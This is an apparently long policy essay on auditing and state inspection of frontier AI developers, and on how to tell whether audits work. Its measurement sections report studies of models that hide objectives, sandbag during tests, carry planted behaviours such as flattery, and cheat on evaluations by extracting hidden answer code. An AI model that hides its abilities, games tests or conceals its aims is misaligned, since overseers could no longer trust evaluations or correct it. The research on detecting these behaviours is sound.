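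Standards alone wouldn't show whether auditors had done what they claimed, so an oversight body would also need to inspect their files, interview their staff and repeat some of their tests, as the PCAOB does for accounting firms. With about five very large developers and two IVO reports a year for each, the body would have about ten reports a year to examine, so it could re-check part of every one instead of relying on a small sample.

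The FRONTIER Act divides these tasks among several bodies. An under secretary of commerce would license IVOs with advice from expert panels and could order repeat assessments. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Under SB 813, California's agency must develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation, and the grounds it has to consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

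The industry can put pressure on any such body. California's working groups on audit standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know which tests are feasible, but they have an interest in tests that their employers can pass. The agency could invite them to comment on technical details and leave votes on the minimum standard to people who don't work for a developer. If the agency published its reasons for each decision, outsiders could see when it had weakened a test at a company's request.

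## Inspection by the state

A government that licenses private auditors still depends on what they report, but it can also send its own inspectors, with legal powers that no contract provides. If a company refuses access, a private auditor can complain, limit its conclusion or give up the job, while a state inspector can get a court order and the company may have to pay a fine.

### What the law adds

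Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector usually needs a warrant if the employer refuses entry. The inspector can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that the agency chose the workplace under a neutral plan, such as random selection from dangerous industries.

Regulators can also demand records, and a US company can't withhold them on the grounds that they would incriminate it. Individuals can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them personally, but if they answer and knowingly lie to a federal inspector, they can face up to five years in prison. Misleading a private auditor usually carries much less risk.

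A legislature can also let inspectors collect evidence outside the company. Suppose a developer says it has deleted an unapproved copy of its model weights. A private auditor can examine the logs the developer agreed to share, but an inspector could order the developer's cloud provider to hand over its records and could question a former engineer whose contract forbids talking to outsiders.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

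State inspection is most intensive where inspectors work on site all year. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at the country's nuclear plants, normally at least two per site. They watch work in the control room, check safety equipment and read the plant's records of faults. Specialists from regional offices join them for larger inspections. The NRC can fine the owner for violations they find or order the plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom.

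Federal regulations entitle these inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they meet the plant's rules on security and radiation. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can speak to workers privately, and the owner may not punish a worker for raising a safety concern with them. This access is close to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI, except that the owner of a nuclear plant can't narrow it later.

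Inspectors who spend years with the same people may start to see problems the way the plant's managers do, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each inspector can stay at one site. Inspectors can also miss problems despite being there every day, as they did with the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Two resident inspectors at a frontier developer could read the incident log every morning, sit in on launch meetings and hear the chance remarks that embedded evaluators at OpenAI mostly miss. But NRC inspectors also rely on a nuclear plant's licence, which specifies which equipment must work and what the operators must do if it fails. Until AI developers have comparably detailed rules, resident inspectors would see many worrying things that they couldn't call violations.

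### Which audits the state should run

A government that can't inspect everything needs a way to decide which audits to do itself. To find one, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine existing audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). Eight are in the United States and one is in the European Union, and they include aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio equipment and cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

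Public bodies did more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, experts understood the risk poorly, checking a company's claims was expensive, and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few companies. Aviation regulators, for instance, help write the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private bodies gather and judge the evidence under government supervision.

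Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. A government first assesses how critical an audit is on those four conditions. It then identifies who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits. A critical audit needs a public body or experts appointed by one. Private firms can take on audits that are routine and numerous.

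The state could itself run the tests of frontier AI that need the deepest access and concern the worst dangers. To find out whether a model could plan an attack on a power grid, a tester may need access to the model's internals and secret intelligence about real attackers, and the results could help someone carry out the attack. Private firms under public supervision could do governance audits, most security audits and standardised tests that only require sending questions to a model. The state would accredit these firms and penalise poor work.

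The reasoning is plausible, but the nine cases can't show that it leads to better audits. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how regimes divide the work, not how well the regimes perform, and that they assumed an audit is effective when the auditor suits the conditions. Some of their measures are also crude. They gauged public concern by counting news search results, and uncertainty about risks partly by the length of international standards. They rank aviation among the industries with the most public involvement, yet the FAA let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX.

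The state should probably do more of the security audits than this division suggests. An audit of how a developer protects its model weights produces a list of ways to steal them. Government security agencies also know better than most private firms what foreign intelligence services can do.

### How many inspectors

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI audits. They counted the auditing staff of US agencies and scaled the figures to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

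| Field | Auditing staff at the public body | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The range is very wide, and Stein and colleagues call the figures a first, simplistic estimate. One problem is that revenue is a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs. If AI revenue doubled while the number of developers stayed the same, this method would double the estimated number of inspectors.

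The workload gives another estimate of the staff needed. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, inspectors would have about 17 models a year to test. Testing each model for four threats, with 12 people per threat for six weeks, would take 288 person-weeks per model, or about 4,900 a year. At 44 working weeks per person, that is roughly 110 people, not counting managers, lawyers, resident inspectors or supervisors of private auditors. A total in the low hundreds therefore seems reasonable.

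Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to that number, with more than 100 technical staff, though they also do research. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024, but many of them work on other matters, such as promoting the use of AI. The US government had the least stable team in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that a new director of the government's testing centre, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days.

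### Evidence from California and Gujarat

Researchers have rarely been able to measure what state inspections achieve, because inspectors tend to visit the places with the most problems. A factory that has just had a serious accident will probably have fewer accidents the next year whether or not anyone inspects it.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this difficulty by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms picked this way with 409 similar firms that were not. All were single-site firms in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. The study measured injuries by workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

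Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26% relative to the comparison firms. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspected firms were no more likely to close, and their employment, payroll and sales didn't measurably fall. But the estimate for sales is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

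Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn the firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit the firms drawn. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the decline.

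A later study of the federal agency reached a similar result. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each randomly assigned inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

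Targeting mattered even more in Gujarat, where the researchers who had reformed private pollution audits also ran an experiment with government inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants. The researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections, enough to meet the legal minimum. Each was due one visit at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the following three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator had no say in which of the 481 received the extra visits.

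Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that the extra inspections doubled the inspection rate but increased compliance only slightly. They argue this was because the regulator was already visiting the plants that mattered most. When it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to plants without extreme violations. Those plants had little reason to change, since the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties for slightly exceeding pollution limits.

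In a simulation based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. They also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The two results are compatible because the California study measured the effect of a visit compared with no visit, while the Gujarat experiment measured the effect of additional visits when inspectors already went to the worst places. Neither regulator was trying to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to measure a 9% fall in them.

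A state could inspect all of the largest developers, since there are only about five, so its main choice would be where to look inside each company. Suppose a developer has 400 internal projects, 8 of them dangerously unsupervised, and inspectors have time for 20. If they choose at random, they have about a 34% chance of finding at least one of the 8. If incident reports and tips from staff narrow the search to 50 projects that include 6 of the 8, the chance rises to about 96%. Inspectors should still pick a few projects at random from the full 400, because staff may not know about the other 2 or may be hiding them.

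### The European Commission's powers

The EU has gone furthest in giving a public authority legal power over frontier developers. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with stricter ones for the most capable models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

The Commission can order a developer to supply documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API, or deeper access, including to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

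A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. By the deterrence condition, a fine of that size with a 20% chance of detection would deter the company from skipping a safeguard that costs less than €120 million. The €600 million maximum is hundreds of times the maximum fine in Illinois for a first missed audit.

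The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't provide for unannounced visits or resident inspectors. Its definition of such models also excludes those that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission may therefore find it hard to use its powers under the Act on an unreleased model like those OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

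The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, relies on private evaluators for some of this work. Signatories of its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. Both exceptions are understandable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer chooses the evaluator and makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies. The Commission can question that judgement, and the requirement's effectiveness will depend largely on how often it does.

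### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise of a state inspector but not the powers. It tests models before release with the developers' consent. It can't fine a company that refuses, demand the company's records or delay a launch. Its testers have repeatedly found ways around models' safeguards, and developers have used such findings to fix them.

This arrangement helps developers be candid, but the institute needs an invitation, just as METR and Apollo do. A developer can also give it too little time, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A legal right to access would improve the institute's position, and Parliament could preserve some of the candour by giving a different body the power to impose penalties.

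### The US testing programme

American testing also began with agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it access to models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, although no statute makes it permanent.

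The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a secret threshold for how capable a model must be at cyberattacks to count as a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers for up to 30 days with such a model (an earlier draft asked for 90) before they release it to selected partners, and helps choose those partners.

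The order is formally voluntary. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Critics say it became a licensing system anyway. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June essay by a former White House staff member, argues that companies now needed the government's approval without knowing how to get it. It cites the administration's decision to revoke public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and an apparent request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. The essay claims that officials didn't know what safeguards would satisfy them and would therefore refuse every general release until they had a standard. It carries a disclaimer that it doesn't give OpenAI's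 views.

General releases did resume, and OpenAI put its Astra model on sale later in the year. But the complaint about unknown requirements remained valid. The White House completed its testing framework by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). More than a month later it still hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

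An unwritten requirement can be worse for a company than a formal licence. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, which the company can challenge in court. An informal request to hold back a model leaves much less to challenge, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to try. The public is no better off, because it can't tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model or delayed a safe one.

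| | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute | US federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The AI Act | Agreements with developers | Agreements and a voluntary framework |
| Can it demand records? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it examine unreleased models? | Uncertain under the Act | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| Formal penalties | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of a model | None | None under the order |
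| Are its criteria public? | Mostly, in the Act and the code | Partly, through its published methods | Not for the cyber threshold |

### Scarce experts and slow reviews

Hyperdimensional doubts that the US government has the expertise to write a good safety standard. Its author knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI, and reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring. An inspector who doesn't understand a test can't tell whether a developer ran it properly, and companies can pay people who understand it far more than a government can.

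The British institute shows that a government can recruit such people if it makes the effort. Stein and colleagues add that agencies gain expertise by auditing, so a state that leaves all the work to private firms may never learn enough to supervise them. They suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods. They found that technical specialists made up more than 70% of the staff on auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which audits complex products directly. The need for expertise is therefore a reason to build an inspectorate early, since assembling one after a disaster could take years.

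Delay is a more immediate problem. Hyperdimensional points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A 30-day review would take more than a quarter of the 110 days between major models. Inspectors could reduce the delay by starting while the model is still in training and by checking the company's security and governance between releases. The law could also let the developer release the model after a set deadline unless the agency gives written reasons for stopping it. That would protect companies from an agency that never answers, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

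### Political pressure and capture

Giving the state power over releases also gives politicians a way to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. CAISI's new director was removed, reportedly in part because White House officials were concerned about ties to Anthropic.

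Published criteria make it easier to see when officials treat one company differently from another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with secret material and don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The added assessors would help catch honest errors but would protect less against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose them. A right of appeal to a court would protect better.

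Inspectors may also become too close to the companies. Frontier AI has so few employers that an inspector's next job could easily be at a developer they have inspected. To address this, a government can rotate inspectors and impose the same cooling-off periods as for private auditors, who face the same temptation. An agency that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid offending developers, but a legal right of entry removes it.

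These objections are strongest against a broad, secret power to approve every model, and weaker against narrower powers to demand records, enter premises and test for a few severe dangers by published rules. A government could begin with those narrower powers and a small team at each of the largest developers, and leave routine audits to private firms. Whenever the agency stopped a release, it could be required to give written reasons, and a court could quickly review the decision. If a model seemed about to cause a catastrophe, the agency might have to act first and defend its reasons in court a few days later.

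## How to tell whether audits work

Even a state inspector with full legal powers or a well-paid private auditor can miss a serious problem. To judge an audit regime, it helps to ask separately whether its audits detect real problems, whether a second auditor would reach the same conclusions, whether the company acts on the findings, and whether harm falls.

An audit regime can do well on one question and badly on another. Two auditors might both find an unmonitored model, but the company might leave it running unmonitored for a year. Or the company might promptly fix everything the auditor lists, but the auditor might have missed the flaw that later causes an accident.

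The literature on AI audits mostly describes what a good audit needs. Brundage and colleagues want independent, expert auditors who have deep access, work rigorously and report clearly. Raji and colleagues compare audit systems by how they choose targets, how independent the auditors are, what legal privileges and professional standards they have, and what must happen after the audit. Nearly all these criteria describe inputs. They are good reasons to expect a better result, and outsiders can check many of them before an audit begins, but an independent expert with full access can still look in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues partly recognise this, since they also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good audits are.

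### What a clean report proves

In an example with invented numbers, 20% of AI systems have a serious hidden flaw. A careful auditor finds 60% of these flaws and raises false alarms about 10% of the sound systems. A lenient auditor finds only 20% of the flaws but raises false alarms about just 2% of the sound systems. If each audits 1,000 systems, the results are:

| | Careful auditor | Lenient auditor |
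|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems caught | 120 | 40 |
| Flawed systems passed | 80 | 160 |
| Sound systems wrongly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Sound systems passed | 720 | 784 |
| Chance that a system with a clean report is flawed | 80 in 800, or 10% | 160 in 944, or 17% |
| Chance that a system with a bad report is flawed | 120 in 200, or 60% | 40 in 56, or 71% |

In general, if *r* is the share of systems with a flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report is

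*r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)].

A clean report from the careful auditor halves the estimated risk of a serious flaw, while an identically worded one from the lenient auditor barely changes it. The lenient auditor is also right more often when it reports a flaw, so an auditor whose criticisms always prove correct may be missing many flaws. The remaining risk depends on how common such flaws are. If half of all systems had one, a clean report from the careful auditor would still leave a 31% chance of a serious flaw.

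Readers therefore need to know *d* and *f* to interpret a clean report. The most direct way to measure them is to give auditors systems with known flaws.

### Tests with a known answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by illegitimate means and to conceal that aim. Four teams of researchers who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. That is encouraging, but with only four attempts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

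*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that included sound models as well as flawed ones. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid abilities during tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

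The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, and the team identified the sandbagger it had missed earlier. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training sometimes also improved harmless models. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models can't provide a reliable detection rate. They recommend that developers use such training to remove sandbagging, which worked better than detecting it.

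AI systems can now conduct audits, which makes it practical to repeat a test many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely admitted to the behaviour when asked. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. When it could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used another AI system to generate many varied prompts, the figure rose to 58.0%.

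Tools for examining a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only queried it. But in the sandbagging game, queries alone failed and training the models worked best, so auditors may still need deeper access. The access they need seems to depend on whether they are looking for a hidden habit or a hidden ability.

When auditors are tested on models with planted behaviours, the "known" answer may be less certain than it looks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models from AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. So an auditor who reports nothing unusual about one of the other six may not have missed much.

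False alarms can be a problem even when an audit finds nearly every flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, 24 of which had a planted flaw. Astra could only query the models, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also listed about 11 checkable problems per audit, and 60% of them failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable problems weren't in the model. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, and a short program written for the task found every planted flaw, so the 96% detection rate is little evidence of how well Astra would audit frontier AI. The long list of doubtful findings is more relevant, because staff at a developer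 would have to investigate each one.

### What planted flaws leave out

Researchers can't be sure whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find because they added each behaviour through narrow training, which can leave visible traces. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find than accidental flaws because a team designed them to fool auditors. Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can measure *d* but not *f*.

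The larger gap is that all these tests concern models, so none of them can show whether an auditor would notice that warnings reach the board too late, that engineers are afraid to raise concerns, or that a research team keeps an unregistered copy of a model.

With the board's permission, an outside body could test auditors by planting organisational problems. It could place a dummy file labelled as model weights on an unapproved server, remove the approval record for a minor change and let a test alert go unanswered. If auditors found 6 of 10 such problems, their detection rate would be about 60%, though with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Very few people should know about the exercise, because staff who knew might tip off the auditors. Some problems, such as a culture of fear, could not be planted ethically or created for a week and then removed.

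### Whether two auditors agree

For problems that nobody can plant as a test, a regime can send in a second auditor who has the same access but hasn't seen the first report. The share of serious findings that both auditors reach is then the indicator of how well the audits work.

The same auditor can reach different conclusions when it repeats an audit. In one AuditBench test, an AI auditor found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, so two runs picked at random from the 16 would agree only 47% of the time. With a better tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and two runs would agree 88% of the time. Disagreement is likely to grow as audits cover more. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation.

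However, auditors can agree and still be wrong. In Liu and Yang's study, the three audits of each model either all found the planted flaw or, for one model, all missed it.

Comparing two independent audits can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all problems. Its 12 findings would then be 60% of about 20 problems, of which the two auditors together found 16 and missed 4. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if both auditors tend to find the same obvious problems, so the 4 should be treated as a minimum.

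When two assessments differ, the reason matters more than the size of the gap. Anthropic reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR calculated 1.9 times using Anthropic's own index. METR explained that it had included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also said that, allowing for other uncertainties, the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, a range that is more informative than a single number.

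### Re-inspection in accounting

Accounting has the most experience checking completed audits. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, examines a selection of audits each year and reports how many had serious deficiencies, meaning that the accounting firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

A PCAOB staff report found that the quality of financial audits continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). PCAOB inspection reports on the six largest firms also showed better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB, 2026) inspected 120 audit files in 2025 and found significant problems in 23% of them, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. The change from 2024 means little because it amounts to about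 one file, but the fall since 2023 is more substantial.

Regulators select many audits for inspection because they look risky, so such figures do not mean that about a quarter of all audits are deficient. Suppose there are 1,000 audits, and 30% of the 200 risky ones are deficient, compared with 5% of the other 800. The true rate is 10%. If inspectors examine 100 risky audits and 20 others, they will find about 31 deficient ones, a rate of 26%. If they examine 60 of each the next year, the rate will fall to about 18%, although no auditor has improved. The published rate can also be too low, because inspectors usually examine only parts of an audit and may miss faults in those parts.

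A falling rate could also mean that inspectors have become more lenient. There is no direct evidence of this in the US, but enforcement against auditors has declined. *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors that year by the PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission, down from 58 in 2024. Total penalties fell by 66%. To tell whether audits have improved or oversight has changed, a regulator could publish the rate for a randomly selected group each year and have a second team of inspectors repeat some of the inspections.

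More than 20 years after Congress created the PCAOB, one of its board members was still asking whether it should formally define audit quality, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026). AI regulators should start measuring audit quality before they have a perfect definition, but they should publish the definition they use so that people can tell when it changes.

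### Whether the company acts

Raji and colleagues describe how outside investigations of algorithms have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned or withdrawn products. But companies can also ignore findings or use them as advertising. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a civil liberties group's testing method, while it faced legal action over how it had obtained people's photographs. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account, and they treat what happens after an audit as part of its design. The Gujarat experiment supports this view, since more honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that the regulator was likely to punish.

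The simplest indicator of whether audits work is the share of serious findings that the company has fixed by the agreed date. The auditor should confirm each fix rather than rely on the company's announcement. Serious findings should be counted separately from trivial ones, because a combined total can hide serious problems that remain. A developer that fixes 45 of 50 findings has a repair rate of 90%, but if 6 of the 50 were serious and it fixed only one of those, its rate on serious findings is 17%. The auditor should grade each finding before the company replies. Otherwise, the company will have a reason to argue about the grade instead of planning the repair.

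### When models and companies learn the test

An audit can become less accurate over time because what it measures adapts to it, and this is already happening with AI models. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks the model could complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and scored the cheating, so two competent auditors could read the same transcripts and report very different abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

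An auditor can check whether a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use by comparing records of both. If a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 2 of every 10,000 test sessions but 30 of every 10,000 ordinary ones, the tests understate the problem by a factor of 15. The comparison works only if the tasks are similar and the records are complete.

Companies adapt too, particularly when the criteria stay the same for years. In the South African hospital trial, compliance with inspection standards rose much more than the quality of care did. Fixed criteria can also leave out something important from the start. Until 2019, according to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular test of facial recognition software didn't measure differences between demographic groups. Software could do well on the test even though some people of Asian and African American origin were up to 100 times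 more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. An auditor could do this by replacing half of its tests each year and keeping the other half so that results can still be compared across years. If a developer scored 60 one year, then 90 on the old tests and 63 on new tests of similar difficulty the next, most of the gain on the old tests would probably come from learning them.

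### Whether harm falls

The most important purpose of audits is to prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are too rare to show whether audits do so. An audit regime therefore has to count less serious events that might lead to one, such as agents gaining unauthorized access. It should divide the count by how much the agents are used, since a company that doubles its use will probably have more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before.

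A good audit can raise the published count of incidents by improving detection, even when fewer incidents occur. Suppose a developer has 100 such incidents in a year and detects 40. After an audit, it has 75 and detects 60. The published count rises by half while the real number falls by a quarter. The study of California's workplace inspections avoided a similar problem by using compensation claims instead of companies' own injury logs. AI has no such independent record yet, but a developer can estimate how much it misses by staging harmless incidents and seeing how many its monitoring system detects.

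Even a real fall in problems doesn't show that the audits caused it, because models and safeguards change at the same time. There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial of audited and unaudited companies, but a trial within one company is possible. Suppose a developer has 400 research projects and randomly chooses 200 for audits in the first half of the year. If a later check finds unmonitored models in 4% of the audited projects and 10% of the others, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The trial might understate the effect, since teams still waiting for an audit may hear what the auditors look for and fix problems beforehand. It would also measure the audits' effect on safeguards rather than on harm.

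### What to publish each year

An audit regime could publish six statistics a year without revealing how a developer trains its models. Each statistic needs some context, because a developer or an auditor could otherwise improve it without improving safety.

| Measure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found, and share of sound systems wrongly flagged | How many flaws there were, of what kinds, and who planted them |
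| Share of serious findings that a second auditor also reached | Whether the second auditor had the same access and worked without seeing the first report |
| Share of re-inspected audits with serious deficiencies | Separate rates for audits chosen at random and those chosen for risk |
| Share of serious findings repaired on time, as confirmed by the auditor | How long each overdue repair has been outstanding |
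| Difference between results on old and new tests | How the auditor made sure the tests were equally difficult |
| Serious incidents per million hours of use | Share of staged incidents that the developer's monitoring detected |

The group of largest developers has only about five members, so one or two cases could change a year's percentages a lot. The regime should therefore also publish the underlying counts and totals for the past three years. The body that oversees the auditors should compile the figures, since auditors and developers both have an interest in good results. It could begin with the repair rate, which auditors can measure without new science by going back to check whether problems were fixed.
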